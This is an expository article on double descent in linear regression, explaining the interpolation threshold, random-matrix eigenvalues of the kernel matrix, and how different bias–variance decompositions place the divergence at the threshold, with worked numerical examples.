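# Bias and variance of an overparameterised predictor near the interpolation threshold

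## Fitting data exactly and the interpolation threshold

Supervised learning fits a model to examples, each pairing an input with a label, by adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs come close to the labels. The aim is a low error on inputs outside the training set. Statisticians divide that error into bias and variance, and this division long supported the advice to use an intermediate number of parameters, since a model with too few misses the pattern and one with too many fits the noise. Overparameterised models have more parameters than an exact fit requires, yet many of them fit every training label and still predict well. Bad predictions tend to come from models with only just enough capacity for an exact fit. Researchers call that point the interpolation threshold because, in statistics, interpolation means passing exactly through the data.

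### The linear predictor

A training set consists of P pairs (xμ, yμ), with μ = 1, …, P, where each input xμ is a list of N0 numbers. Each label yμ is the true target function's value y(xμ) plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ0². This variance is called the label noise. At a new input x, a predictor f has squared error (f(x) − y(x))², and the test error is the mean squared error over new inputs. Some authors compare the prediction with a noisy test label instead, which adds the constant σ0² to the test error and does not move its peak.

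The linear predictor is simple enough to solve and already shows the peak:

f(x) = w·x/√N0

Here w is a vector of N0 weights, and the factor 1/√N0 keeps the outputs moderate when the input dimension N0 is large. The notation follows Li and Sompolinsky (2020), *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, including the load α0 = P/N0, which is the number of samples per input dimension.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) connects linear models to very large neural networks. In some settings, training moves the weights of such a network only slightly from their random starting values, so a first-order expansion around those values describes the trained network well. The expansion is nonlinear in the input but linear in the parameters, so fitting it is linear regression.

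### One, two and three samples

Take N0 = 2 and absorb the factor √2 into the inputs, so that the prediction is w1 times the first coordinate plus w2 times the second. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1). The first training input is (1, 1), where the target is 2, and noise raises the label to 2.2. The weight vectors with zero training error are those on the line w1 + w2 = 2.2, including (1.1, 1.1), (2.2, 0) and (−10, 12.2). At the new input (1, −1), where the target is 0, these three predict 0, 2.2 and −22.2.

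Adding (1, −1) to the training set with the noisy label −0.2 gives a second condition, w1 − w2 = −0.2. It meets the line at one point, (1, 1.2), so only these weights fit both samples exactly. A third sample at (1, 2), where the target value is 3, might have the label 3.1. The weights (1, 1.2) predict 3.4 there, so no weights fit all three samples exactly, and least squares gives the weights with the smallest total squared error.

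The same counting works in any dimension, with P equations in N0 unknowns. When P < N0, the exact fits form a flat space of dimension N0 − P. When P = N0 there is one exact fit, and when P > N0 there is generally none. The linear predictor can therefore fit at most N0 generic samples exactly. This maximum is its capacity, and its interpolation threshold is at α0 = 1.

"Generic" covers two conditions that Li and Sompolinsky state. First, the inputs must point in sufficiently different directions. If the second input had been (2, 2), its equation would have either repeated the first or contradicted it. Second, the labels must not be an exact linear function of the inputs. Without noise, all three lines in the example pass through (1, 1), and an exact fit exists for any number of samples.

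Capacity is harder to determine for other models. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, equate it with the number of parameters. When a model has several outputs, they multiply the required number of parameters by the number of outputs. Their two-layer network reached its threshold at roughly 40,000 parameters when they trained it on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. By the same rule, ImageNet, with about a million photographs in a thousand classes, may require about a billion parameters, more than many networks built for it had at the time.

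A model's parameter count can also be a poor guide to its interpolation threshold. Li and Sompolinsky study deep linear networks, which stack several layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. Such a network can have far more parameters than w, but its output is still a linear function of N0 inputs, so its threshold stays at P = N0.

### Choosing among the exact fits

Below the threshold, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, so choosing one requires a rule. The usual choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit whose weight vector has the smallest Euclidean length. In the one-sample example it is (1.1, 1.1), which points along the training input (1, 1). Any weight vector is the sum of a linear combination of the training inputs and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part adds length without changing the predictions on the training inputs,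 so the shortest fit has no perpendicular part.

Gradient descent starting from zero finds this solution without an explicit penalty on the length of the weights. Petersen and Zech (2025) give the argument in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. Each step of gradient descent on the squared training error adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the space spanned by the training inputs, which contains exactly one minimiser of the training error. With a small enough step size, the weights converge to it. From a different starting point, gradient descent leaves the component of the weights perpendicular to that space unchanged, so it converges to the minimum-norm interpolator plus that component. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, also approaches the minimum-norm solution as the strength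 of the penalty goes to zero.

A formula for the minimum-norm interpolator requires the kernel matrix. Let X be the N0 × P matrix with the training inputs as its columns, and Y the column of P labels. The kernel matrix is

K0 = (σ²/N0) XᵀX

This is a P × P table of scaled inner products between training inputs, with a positive constant σ² in front that acquires a meaning below. Write k0(x) for the column of the same scaled products between a new input x and each training input. The prediction is then

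f(x) = k0(x)ᵀ K0⁻¹ Y

and the squared length of the weights is σ² Yᵀ K0⁻¹ Y. The constant σ² cancels out of both. For generic inputs the inverse exists up to the threshold, although K0 comes ever closer to being singular on the way there. Models that first transform the input into a list of features have a kernel matrix too, with feature vectors in place of the raw inputs.

Instead of picking one exact fit, one can keep them all and attach a probability to each. Li and Sompolinsky do this with a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over weights that combines an assumption made before any data with the evidence of the training set. The prior assumption is that every weight is an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance σ², the same σ² as in the kernel matrix. The posterior density is proportional to

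exp(−|w|²/2σ²) · exp(−Σμ (f(xμ) − yμ)²/2T)

where the temperature T sets how much training error the distribution tolerates. As T goes to zero below the threshold, only exact fits keep any probability, and shorter ones keep more of it than longer ones. Every exact fit is the minimum-norm interpolator plus some perpendicular vector, and the squared lengths of the two add. The posterior is therefore a Gaussian centred on the minimum-norm interpolator, with standard deviation σ along each of the N0 − P free directions. With the single sample above, it is a bell curve along the line w1 + w2 = 2.2 with its centre at (1.1, 1.1). The prior variance σ² and the label noise σ0² are unrelated, despite the similar symbols: σ² describes how widely the weights range before training, σ0² how wrong the labels are.

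### Bias, variance and the second descent

Bias and variance are properties of a collection of predictors rather than a single one. At a new input, the bias part of the error is the squared error of the collection's average prediction, and the variance part is the mean squared distance of the individual predictions from that average. In the textbook version, the collection comes from repeatedly drawing a new training set and refitting the model. Small models then have high bias because even their average prediction misses the target, and larger models have high variance because each one fits the random quirks of its own training set. The sum of the two parts follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows.

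Belkin and colleagues extended the U-shaped curve of test error to larger models. They fitted a random features model to 10,000 images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. This model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. When several exact fits existed, they chose the one with the smallest norm. Test error fell at first, then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, where the fit first became exact and the model had no predictive ability as a classifier. Past the peak, the error fell again and ended lower than the bottom of the U. They named this shape double descent and also found it in fully connected two-layer networks and random forests.

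The norm of the weights also peaked at the interpolation threshold. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues measured a (rescaled) norm of about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve was visibly smoother. An exact fit with n features remains an exact fit with n + 1 if the extra weight is zero, so beyond the threshold the smallest norm that fits the data cannot increase as features are added. Petersen and Zech prove this, and also prove that for the least favourable labels of a given size, the norm grows with every added feature until the threshold. A small norm does not guarantee a lower error beyond the threshold than before it. Hastie and colleagues show that for a linear target and inputs with no preferred direction, the lowest error lies on the underparameterised side, and as the number of parameters keeps growing,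 the error approaches that of always predicting zero.

The peak appears when test error is plotted against either model size or the number of samples. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that, with the dimension fixed, extra samples can raise the test error on the way to the threshold. Increasing model size crosses the threshold in the opposite direction from adding samples, because parameters that raise capacity lower the load, while samples raise it. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) adds training time as another axis.

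In deep linear networks, Li and Sompolinsky find a peak in the error when they vary the training set size P, but the error changes monotonically when they widen the hidden layers and keep the training set fixed. They reserve the phrase "genuine double descent" for an error that is non-monotonic in the number of parameters, so by their definition these networks do not show it.

### From 1989 to the name

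Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers might have overlooked the effect because classical statistics usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, and the fields that used richer models almost always regularised them, which hides the peak. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in a letter to the same journal, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, that researchers had not overlooked it. Vallet and colleagues had demonstrated it in 1989 on artificial data, for classifiers trained by minimum-norm linear regression, with the number of samples on the horizontal axis. In 1990 Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical result, showing that in the limit of large dimension, and in particular settings, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as the ratio of samples to dimension moves away from 1 in either direction.

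Work on real data followed. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin showed that adding purely random features to the input can improve a classifier at the peak. The threshold explains this result, which makes little sense under the old advice. Duin's curves of 2000, with the number of features on the horizontal axis, look much like those that Belkin and colleagues published in 2019. Loog and colleagues also point out that some linear classifiers show no peak. In Duin's experiments, support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, showed an ordinary monotonic curve. The letter acknowledges that Belkin and colleagues extended the work to a wider range of models, from random forests to two-layer neural networks.

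The effect has since come to seem somewhat less remarkable. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes it as "hardly a modern deep learning phenomenon", because it has been known for a long time and also occurs in linear models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of how language models improve with scale generally do not show it, possibly because of early stopping and the training method. It adds that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. Neither paper's point affects the linear case, where the peak has been proved to occur.

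### Which part of the error diverges?

Even in the linear case, published accounts of the peak appear to contradict each other. Hastie and colleagues find that when a correctly specified linear model has fewer parameters than samples, its error is entirely variance and diverges as the number of parameters approaches the number of samples. They attribute the second descent, past the threshold, to falling variance. This is the common view. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) lists the interpolation threshold in a table of physical analogies as a critical point "marked by diverging estimator variance".

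For Gaussian inputs, Li and Sompolinsky find that the variance of the predictor shrinks to zero as α0 approaches 1 from below, and that on both sides of the threshold the bias dominates the error and diverges in proportion to 1/|1 − α0|. Their networks are linear, and above the threshold their predictor is exactly the least-squares fit that Hastie and colleagues analyse. Both groups find that the test error diverges at α0 = 1, but Li and Sompolinsky count the divergence as bias, whereas Hastie and colleagues count it as variance.

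## How the kernel matrix becomes singular

Both accounts attribute the peak to the inverse of the kernel matrix K0, which appears in the minimum-norm prediction k0(x)ᵀ K0⁻¹ Y. This inverse becomes very large as the number of samples P approaches the input dimension N0. A square matrix is singular when it has no inverse. How close K0 is to singular depends only on the training inputs, while the labels and their noise determine how much the large inverse harms the prediction. The constant σ² cancels out of the prediction, so it is enough to study the matrix XᵀX/N0.

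### Training inputs that nearly cancel

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. For XᵀX/N0, an eigenvector b is a list of P coefficients, one for each training input, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The sum of the training inputs weighted by these coefficients is the vector Xb, whose squared length is N0λ. A small eigenvalue means that some combination of the training inputs nearly cancels. If a combination cancels exactly, its eigenvalue is zero and the matrix is singular. Inverting a nonsingular matrix keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each λ with 1/λ, so an eigenvalue of 0.001 becomes 1,000.

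The earlier example with true weights (1, 1) had the perpendicular training inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). These coordinates already include the factor 1/√N0, so we examine XᵀX without dividing by N0 again. Both of its eigenvalues were 2, and label errors of 0.2 and −0.2 moved the fitted weights only to (1, 1.2). Suppose instead that the second input is (1, 0.9), with target 1.9, and the label errors are the same. The labels are then 2.2 and 1.7, and only the weights (−2.8, 5) fit both. At the new input (1, −1), where the target is 0, these weights predict −7.8.

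The two inputs now point in almost the same direction. The first times 0.69 minus the second times 0.72 is almost zero, and the eigenvalues of XᵀX are now about 3.8 and 0.0026. The true targets at the two inputs differ by 0.1, but the noisy labels differ by 0.5, and fitting that difference between such similar inputs requires large weights.

### The eigenvalues of Gaussian inputs

With many random inputs, near-cancellation becomes almost unavoidable close to the threshold. The standard calculation assumes that every coordinate of every input is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) proves double descent for such inputs, which it compares to white noise. It uses them for clarity, although they are seldom useful in practice.

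The diagonal entries of XᵀX/N0 are the squared lengths of the inputs divided by N0, so they are close to 1 and the eigenvalues average about 1 at every load. Their spread, however, grows with the load. When P and N0 both become large at a fixed load α0 = P/N0 of at most 1, the eigenvalues follow a distribution that Marchenko and Pastur derived in 1967. Its density is

√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2π α0 λ), with λ₋ = (1 − √α0)² and λ₊ = (1 + √α0)²

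between the edges λ₋ and λ₊, and zero outside them. This law describes proportions, so it would still hold if a handful of eigenvalues strayed below λ₋. A separate result, the Bai–Yin law, covers the extremes, as *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) explains: the smallest and largest eigenvalues converge to the two edges.

| Load α0 | Lower edge λ₋ | 1/λ₋ | Average of 1/λ |
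|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 380 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 0.0001 | 9,900 | 50 |

Over the same range, the upper edge rises only from 2.9 to just under 4. Near the threshold, the lower edge is roughly (1 − α0)²/4, so halving the distance between the load α0 and 1 divides the smallest eigenvalue by about four.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) point out in *Double Descent Demystified* that each new training input probably overlaps with the directions that earlier inputs cover, which leaves less of its length for a new direction. By the time P reaches N0, only one uncovered direction remains, and a random input is unlikely to have a large component along it, so the smallest eigenvalue is likely to be small. Past the threshold, no new directions remain and further samples add length along the existing ones, so the smallest eigenvalue rises again.

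A thought experiment in the lecture slides *more data can hurt* isolates the effect of a single sample. It starts with N0 − 1 inputs of length √N0, each along a different coordinate axis, so every eigenvalue of XᵀX/N0 is 1. It then adds one Gaussian input, whose coordinate along the remaining axis is g. Subtracting suitable multiples of the old inputs from the new one leaves only this coordinate. Scaling the coefficients of this combination to unit length shows that the smallest eigenvalue is now at most about g²/(2N0). For N0 = 100 and g near 1, one ordinary sample lowers the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to about 0.005 or less.

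At load 1 the lower edge reaches zero. The density near zero is about 1/(π√λ), which puts some 6% of the eigenvalues below 0.01. At any finite size the smallest eigenvalue is still positive, and Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random matrices*, describe its distribution. For Gaussian inputs Edelman had already shown that the probability of N0²λ being at most t, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue, approaches

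1 − exp(−t/2 − √t)

The smallest eigenvalue is therefore of order 1/N0². Its median is about 0.3/N0², or 0.00003 when N0 is 100. Tao and Vu prove that the same limit holds for any independent entries with mean zero and variance 1, if sufficiently high moments are finite. In their simulations with matrices of size 100, entries that were +1 or −1 with equal probability gave nearly the same curve as Gaussian entries. It therefore matters much less here that the inputs are Gaussian than that their coordinates are independent.

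### The average inverse eigenvalue

Looking only at the smallest eigenvalue overstates the problem, because most eigenvalues are not close to it. Label noise is equally strong in every direction, so its effect on a typical prediction depends on the average of 1/λ over all the eigenvalues. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives this average exactly for Gaussian inputs of any finite size.

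The average eigenvalue of a matrix equals the average of its diagonal entries, so it suffices to find one diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹. The entry belonging to a training input is 1 divided by the squared distance between that input and the space that the other P − 1 inputs span. For two inputs the usual formula for inverting a 2 × 2 matrix confirms this. The entry for x1 is

1 / (|x1|² − (x1·x2)²/|x2|²)

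and the denominator is the squared length of x1 minus the part that lies along x2.

In general, the other inputs span P − 1 dimensions and leave k = N0 − P + 1 dimensions perpendicular to them. A Gaussian input has an independent Gaussian coordinate in each of these, so its squared distance from the others is a sum of k squared Gaussian variables. Statisticians call this a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. Its reciprocal has the average 1/(k − 2) if k is greater than 2. Substituting for k and multiplying by N0, to pass from XᵀX to XᵀX/N0, gives

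average of 1/λ = N0/(N0 − P − 1) ≈ 1/(1 − α0)

where the approximation becomes exact in the limit of large size. This is the source of the values 2, 10 and 50 in the table. The limit can mislead for small problems close to the threshold. With N0 = 100 and P = 98 the exact average is 100, twice the limiting value, whereas with N0 = 10,000 and P = 9,800 it is about 50.

### An infinite average of finite numbers

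The formula breaks down when k is 2 or 1, at P = N0 − 1 and P = N0 respectively. The average of 1/λ is infinite at both sizes, even though XᵀX is invertible with probability 1, because a Gaussian input has zero probability of landing exactly in the subspace spanned by the others.

At P = N0 the squared distance is g², where g is a single Gaussian variable, so the diagonal entry of the inverse is 1/g². Half of all draws give a value below 2.2, but about 0.8% give a value above 10,000, and these contribute at least 80 to the average. The 0.08% above one million contribute at least 800. Each further hundredfold increase in size makes the values only ten times rarer, so their contribution keeps growing and the average is infinite. Repeated simulations at the threshold will still give a finite mean error, but rare draws will keep pushing it upwards as more runs are added.

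Inputs with discrete values can make the matrix exactly singular. For example, if every coordinate is +1 or −1, two training inputs may be identical. Tao and Vu credit Komlós with the first proof that the probability of a singular matrix still goes to zero as the matrix grows.

Away from the threshold, the error in most individual draws is close to the average. Belkin and colleagues show that at a fixed load other than 1, the error in the fitted weights is close to a finite value with probability approaching 1 as the problem grows.

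### Above the threshold

When P is greater than N0, XᵀX is singular in every draw, because more than N0 vectors in N0 dimensions always have some combination that cancels. The formula with K0⁻¹ no longer applies. The least-squares weights are instead

w = √N0 (XXᵀ)⁻¹ X Y

which contains the inverse of an N0 × N0 matrix. Each entry of XXᵀ is a sum over samples of the product of two input coordinates, so for inputs with mean zero, XXᵀ/P is their empirical covariance matrix. XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The derivation of the average therefore carries over with P and N0 exchanged:

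average of 1/λ = N0/(P − N0 − 1) ≈ 1/(α0 − 1)

Here λ is an eigenvalue of XXᵀ/N0. The average of 1/λ is 50 at load 1.02, 10 at load 1.1 and 2 at load 1.5, so it grows as 1/|1 − α0| on both sides of the threshold. The exact formula is infinite at P = N0 and P = N0 + 1. Together with the result from below the threshold, this means the expected test error with noisy labels is infinite at P = N0 − 1, N0 and N0 + 1, and finite at all other sample sizes.

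Huang and Deng place the peak near the point where the empirical covariance matrix becomes singular. This is accurate if one starts with many samples and removes them, but XXᵀ stays singular at every P below N0, including values where the test error is low. The matrix's small non-zero eigenvalues amplify noise, but its zero eigenvalues do not.

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) shows why by following gradient descent in a linear model. Directions with eigenvalue zero form a "frozen subspace" where no learning occurs, so weights that start at zero stay there. Along every other direction, long training adds an error proportional to σ0²/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 contributes 10,000 times as much error from noise as an eigenvalue of 1, while an eigenvalue of zero contributes none. A gap separates the non-zero eigenvalues from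 zero on either side of the threshold, but it closes when the load is 1.

The same factor appears in the test error for more general features. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) gives a test error that contains 1/(1 − α). As the ridge penalty goes to zero, α approaches the number of directions in which the features vary divided by the number of samples. The paper's linear recurrent networks discount older inputs so quickly that their features vary in only a few directions, and their test error has no peak where the number of samples equals the nominal dimension. Other structures create additional points where the matrix is nearly singular, and *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) reports several peaks for some forms of augmented data.

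### The error along each singular direction

The eigenvalues determine how strongly the inverse can amplify errors in the labels. Whether a particular prediction suffers also depends on the test input and on the label errors themselves. A singular value decomposition of X separates these three influences. The singular values s1, s2, and so on are the square roots of the non-zero eigenvalues of XᵀX. Each sr comes with a unit vector ar in input space and a unit vector br with one coefficient per sample, related by Xbr = sr ar.

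Let w* be the weights of the best possible linear model, and let e be the list of P residuals, the parts of the training labels that this model cannot explain. The residuals include label noise, but they can also come from a target that is not linear. Substituting the labels into the fitted predictor gives

f(x) − w*·x/√N0 = Σr (1/sr)(x·ar)(br·e) − w⊥·x/√N0

where w⊥ is the part of w* perpendicular to all the training inputs. From the threshold upwards, w⊥ is zero. Below it, w⊥ records what the training set could not reveal about the target, and it is never longer than w* itself. Only the sum can diverge, and it has the same form on both sides of the threshold.

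In the example with the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), the inverse of the smaller singular value is 19.5. The component of the test input (1, −1) along the corresponding direction is −1.414, and the component of the residuals is 0.283. The product of these three numbers is −7.8, which is almost the whole error. The test input (1, 1) is almost perpendicular to that direction, so its error is only 0.2. If the labels had no errors, the same two inputs would give exactly the correct weights.

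If only the noise in the labels changes from one draw to the next, the variance of the prediction at x is

σ0² Σr (x·ar)²/sr²

In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) write the average of this quantity over test inputs as a trace that contains the squared inverse of the kernel matrix. When the test inputs have no preferred direction, one of the two inverses cancels and the average is σ0² times the sum of 1/sr². The closed-form test errors for Gaussian inputs follow from this sum and the average inverse eigenvalue.

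### Where the smallest singular value reaches its minimum

The Gaussian calculation puts the peak where the numbers of samples and parameters are equal. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, finds it in the same place without assuming anything about how the inputs are distributed. McKelvey keeps the training set fixed and adds features one at a time, each of which adds a column to the matrix of training features. A standard theorem on interlacing singular values implies that a new feature cannot raise the smallest singular value while there are fewer features than samples, and cannot lower it once there are at least as many. The smallest singular value is therefore at its lowest when the two numbers are equal, and the variance will generally peak there.

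The theorem locates the minimum but does not imply that it is close to zero. McKelvey fitted waves of different frequencies to ten evenly spaced samples, using 500 noisy and 500 noise-free training sets in each setting. The simulations added the same thirty waves in two different orders. When the frequencies increased in steps of 1/30, the first ten waves were so similar on the samples that the matrix was nearly singular, and the test error of the models trained on noisy data peaked at exactly ten features. When the first ten waves were instead perpendicular to one another on the samples, all ten singular values equalled √10. The peak disappeared, and noisy training data gave about the same test error as noise-free data.

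These test points lay halfway between the training points. When McKelvey tested at the training points, the error of the models with ten or more features equalled the noise level and did not peak, even with the nearly singular matrix. This is because, in the sum over singular directions, the component of a training input x along ar is proportional to sr, which cancels the factor 1/sr.

### Removing one factor at a time

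Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula by fitting ordinary linear regression to four datasets. Three were real public datasets chosen because they were easy to obtain: California Housing, Diabetes and the World Health Organization's Life Expectancy data. The fourth was synthetic, with labels from a known model. As the number of training samples increased, the test error spiked at the interpolation threshold in all four. In the real datasets, the smallest non-zero singular value was lowest near the same point.

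They then repeated the fits with one factor of the sum removed:

- **Inverse singular values.** They deleted every singular value of the training inputs below a cutoff, and tried a range of cutoffs. The spike shrank or disappeared. A ridge penalty has a similar effect by keeping small eigenvalues away from zero.
- **Test components.** They projected the test inputs onto the leading singular directions of the training inputs, so that no test input had a component along a weak direction. Again the spike shrank or disappeared.
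- **Residuals.** They fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced every label with that model's prediction, which made the target exactly linear. The spike disappeared.

The 2023 preprint describes all three changes as preventing double descent. *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, by Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues, states more carefully that each change "partially or wholly prevents the divergence". The first two experiments are not fully independent, because deleting a singular value and removing the test input's component along the same direction both remove the same term from the fitted prediction. And because the formula is an algebraic identity, removing any factor completely had to remove the corresponding terms. The empirical finding is that ordinary tabular data, whose columns are neither Gaussian nor independent, contain all three factors strongly enough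 to produce a spike.

The datasets differed more above the interpolation threshold, where parameters outnumber samples. Test error was low for California Housing, Diabetes and the synthetic data but remained high for Life Expectancy. *Double Descent Demystified*, the ICLR Blogposts version of the work, attributes this to the term containing w⊥, because the inverse singular values are no longer extreme so far from the threshold.

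The same version reports experiments that strengthen a factor instead of removing it. Moving test inputs along the weakest singular directions sharply increased their error. Shifting the training residuals along the corresponding combination of samples raised the test error by one to three orders of magnitude without changing the training error.

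## Three ways to split the same error into bias and variance

Li and Sompolinsky count the diverging error as bias, while Hastie and colleagues count it as variance. Both can be right because they average over different things. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, use a third average, the textbook one, and argue that the others have caused much of the confusion about double descent. All three versions have exact formulas for Gaussian inputs and a linear target, so we can see where each puts the divergence.

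### The identity

Take a fixed test input x and write t for the target value y(x). Let F be a prediction at x that varies for some reason, such as noise in the training labels. Write E for the average over that variation and m = E[F] for the average prediction. Then

F − t = (F − m) + (m − t)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (F − m)², (m − t)² and the cross term 2(m − t)(F − m). Since m and t do not vary, the average of the cross term is 2(m − t) times the average of F − m, which is zero by the definition of m. This leaves

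E[(F − t)²] = (m − t)² + E[(F − m)²]

The term (m − t)² is the squared bias, which many authors call the bias, and E[(F − m)²] is the variance. Averaging each term over the test inputs splits the whole test error into squared bias and variance.

The proof does not depend on why F varies, so the identity holds for every source of variation. A statement such as "the bias diverges" is therefore incomplete unless we say what changes from one prediction to the next and what stays the same.

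Suppose the target value is 10 and there are two equally likely sets of training inputs, A and B, each with two equally likely sets of label errors. With inputs A the model predicts 7 or 9, and with inputs B it predicts 11 or 17. The squared errors are 9, 1, 1 and 49, with a mean of 15. The mean prediction over all four cases is 11, so the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 14. If the inputs stay fixed and only the label errors vary, the mean prediction is 8 for A and 14 for B. The squared bias is then 4 for A and 16 for B, and the variance is 1 for A and 9 for B, which average to 10 and 5. If the inputs and label errors are both fixed, each prediction is its own mean, so the variance is 0 and the squared bias averages 15.

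### What changes and what stays fixed

Li and Sompolinsky keep the training set fixed, including the noise in its labels, and draw the weight vector from the posterior distribution over exact fits. The bias over solutions is the squared error of the average fitted predictor, and the variance over solutions is the spread of the fitted predictors around that average.

Hastie and colleagues keep the training inputs fixed, along with the random features if the model has any. Each draw adds fresh noise to the true target values at those inputs, and the minimum-norm rule returns one predictor per draw. This gives the bias and variance over label noise.

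In the textbook version, each draw is a new training set, with new inputs and new noise. Most authors also vary any other random element of training, such as the initial weights, although Rocks and Mehta object to this. The linear model has no such element, so their objection does not affect it.

### Moving error from variance to bias

The law of total variance connects these splits. Sort the possible predictions into groups, for example one group for each set of training inputs. Then

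total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group averages

In the example, this gives 14 = 5 + 9. The group averages, 8 and 14, each lie 3 away from the overall average of 11, so their variance is 3² = 9. Fixing the inputs removes this 9 from the variance. The total error stays at 15, so the bias rises from 1 to 10. Fixing the labels as well moves the remaining 5 from the variance to the bias. On average, fixing more sources of variation never lowers the bias or raises the variance.

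Fixing the inputs leaves the expected error unchanged but, with the definitions above, gives higher bias and lower variance, by the law of total variance. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) agrees about the expected error but says that fixing the inputs gives lower bias and higher variance, so it seems to have swapped the two words. The paper's theorem covers the case where the inputs vary. It shows that for a two-layer linear network, in a limit with far more samples than input dimensions, the bias falls steadily as the network widens, while the variance rises and then falls.

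### Gaussian inputs and a linear target

Take the same Gaussian inputs as in the eigenvalue calculation, and let the target be y(x) = w*·x/√N0. Give the target unit strength, meaning that its mean square over test inputs is 1, so that |w*|² = N0. A model that always predicts zero then has a test error of exactly 1. Because the coordinates of a test input are independent, the test error of any weight vector w is

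|w − w*|²/N0

and the problem reduces to how far the fitted weights lie from the true ones.

Below the threshold, w* splits into a part w∥ inside the space that the training inputs span and a part w⊥ perpendicular to it. With noise-free labels, the minimum-norm interpolator would be w∥. Fitting the label errors adds a vector n inside the same space, so the fitted weights differ from w* by n − w⊥. Because n and w⊥ are perpendicular, the test error is |w⊥|²/N0 + |n|²/N0 by Pythagoras.

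Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so the P-dimensional subspace they span is randomly oriented. On average, projecting any fixed vector onto this subspace keeps a fraction P/N0 = α0 of its squared length, so the average of |w⊥|²/N0 is 1 − α0.

For the noise, let e be the list of label errors. Then n = √N0 X(XᵀX)⁻¹e, and |n|²/N0 simplifies to eᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹e. The errors are independent with variance σ0², so averaging over them leaves σ0² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. There are P such entries, and each averages 1/(N0 − P − 1), by the same chi-squared argument that gave the average inverse eigenvalue. The expected test error is

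(1 − α0) + σ0² P/(N0 − P − 1)

for every P up to N0 − 2. Belkin and colleagues prove this as part of a more general result, in which the model may leave out some of the input coordinates that the target depends on. The omitted coordinates then act as additional label noise.

If only the label noise varies, n averages to zero, so the average fitted weights are w∥. The bias is then the error from the component of the true weights outside the span of the training inputs. It equals 1 − α0 on average, and the variance is σ0² P/(N0 − P − 1).

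If the inputs vary as well, w∥ changes from one training set to the next. Its average, α0w*, points in the right direction but is too short by a fraction 1 − α0, so the bias over training sets is only (1 − α0)². The rest of the missed part, (1 − α0) − (1 − α0)² = α0(1 − α0), is variance.

That last step gives an error from missed directions of (1 − α0)², which is smaller than the average for a single fit. A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the true weights be (1, 1), as before. One noise-free training input along the first axis gives the fit (1, 0), and one along the second axis gives (0, 1). Each fit lies at squared distance 1 from the true weights, whose squared length is 2, so each misses half of it. The average of the two fits is (0.5, 0.5), which misses a quarter, and the other quarter is the spread of the two fits around their average.

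Over solutions, the average predictor is the minimum-norm interpolator itself, so its whole error is bias. The spread of the posterior along the N0 − P free directions adds σ²(N0 − P)/N0 = σ²(1 − α0) to the test error of a single draw. The expected error of a posterior draw is thus

(1 − α0)² + α0(1 − α0) + σ0² P/(N0 − P − 1) + σ²(1 − α0)

and the splits differ only in where they cut this sum. Over training sets, the bias is (1 − α0)² and everything after it is variance. Fixing the inputs moves the cut to the right of α0(1 − α0), and fixing the labels as well moves it to the right of the noise term. Only the noise term diverges, so the divergence changes from variance to bias at the moment the label noise stops varying. For the minimum-norm interpolator, σ²(1 − α0) drops out of the sum and the rest stays the same.

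Above the threshold, the training inputs span the whole space, so they constrain every component of w*. The least-squares weights are w* plus a contribution from the noise, which gives an expected error of σ0² N0/(P − N0 − 1). This error is all variance when we average over label noise or training sets, but all bias when we average over solutions, because only one linear predictor minimises the training error and so the variance over solutions is zero.

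### The three splits in numbers

The table below uses N0 = 100, σ0² = 0.1 and σ² = 1. Each cell gives the bias and then the variance, averaged over training sets. The training-set and label-noise columns are for the minimum-norm interpolator, or for the least-squares fit at P = 102. The solutions column is for a posterior draw, so below the threshold its total is larger by 1 − α0.

| Samples P | Over training sets | Over label noise | Over solutions |
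|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 / 0.352 | 0.50 / 0.102 | 0.602 / 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.01 / 1.09 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 1.10 / 0.10 |
| 98 | 0.0004 / 9.82 | 0.02 / 9.80 | 9.82 / 0.02 |
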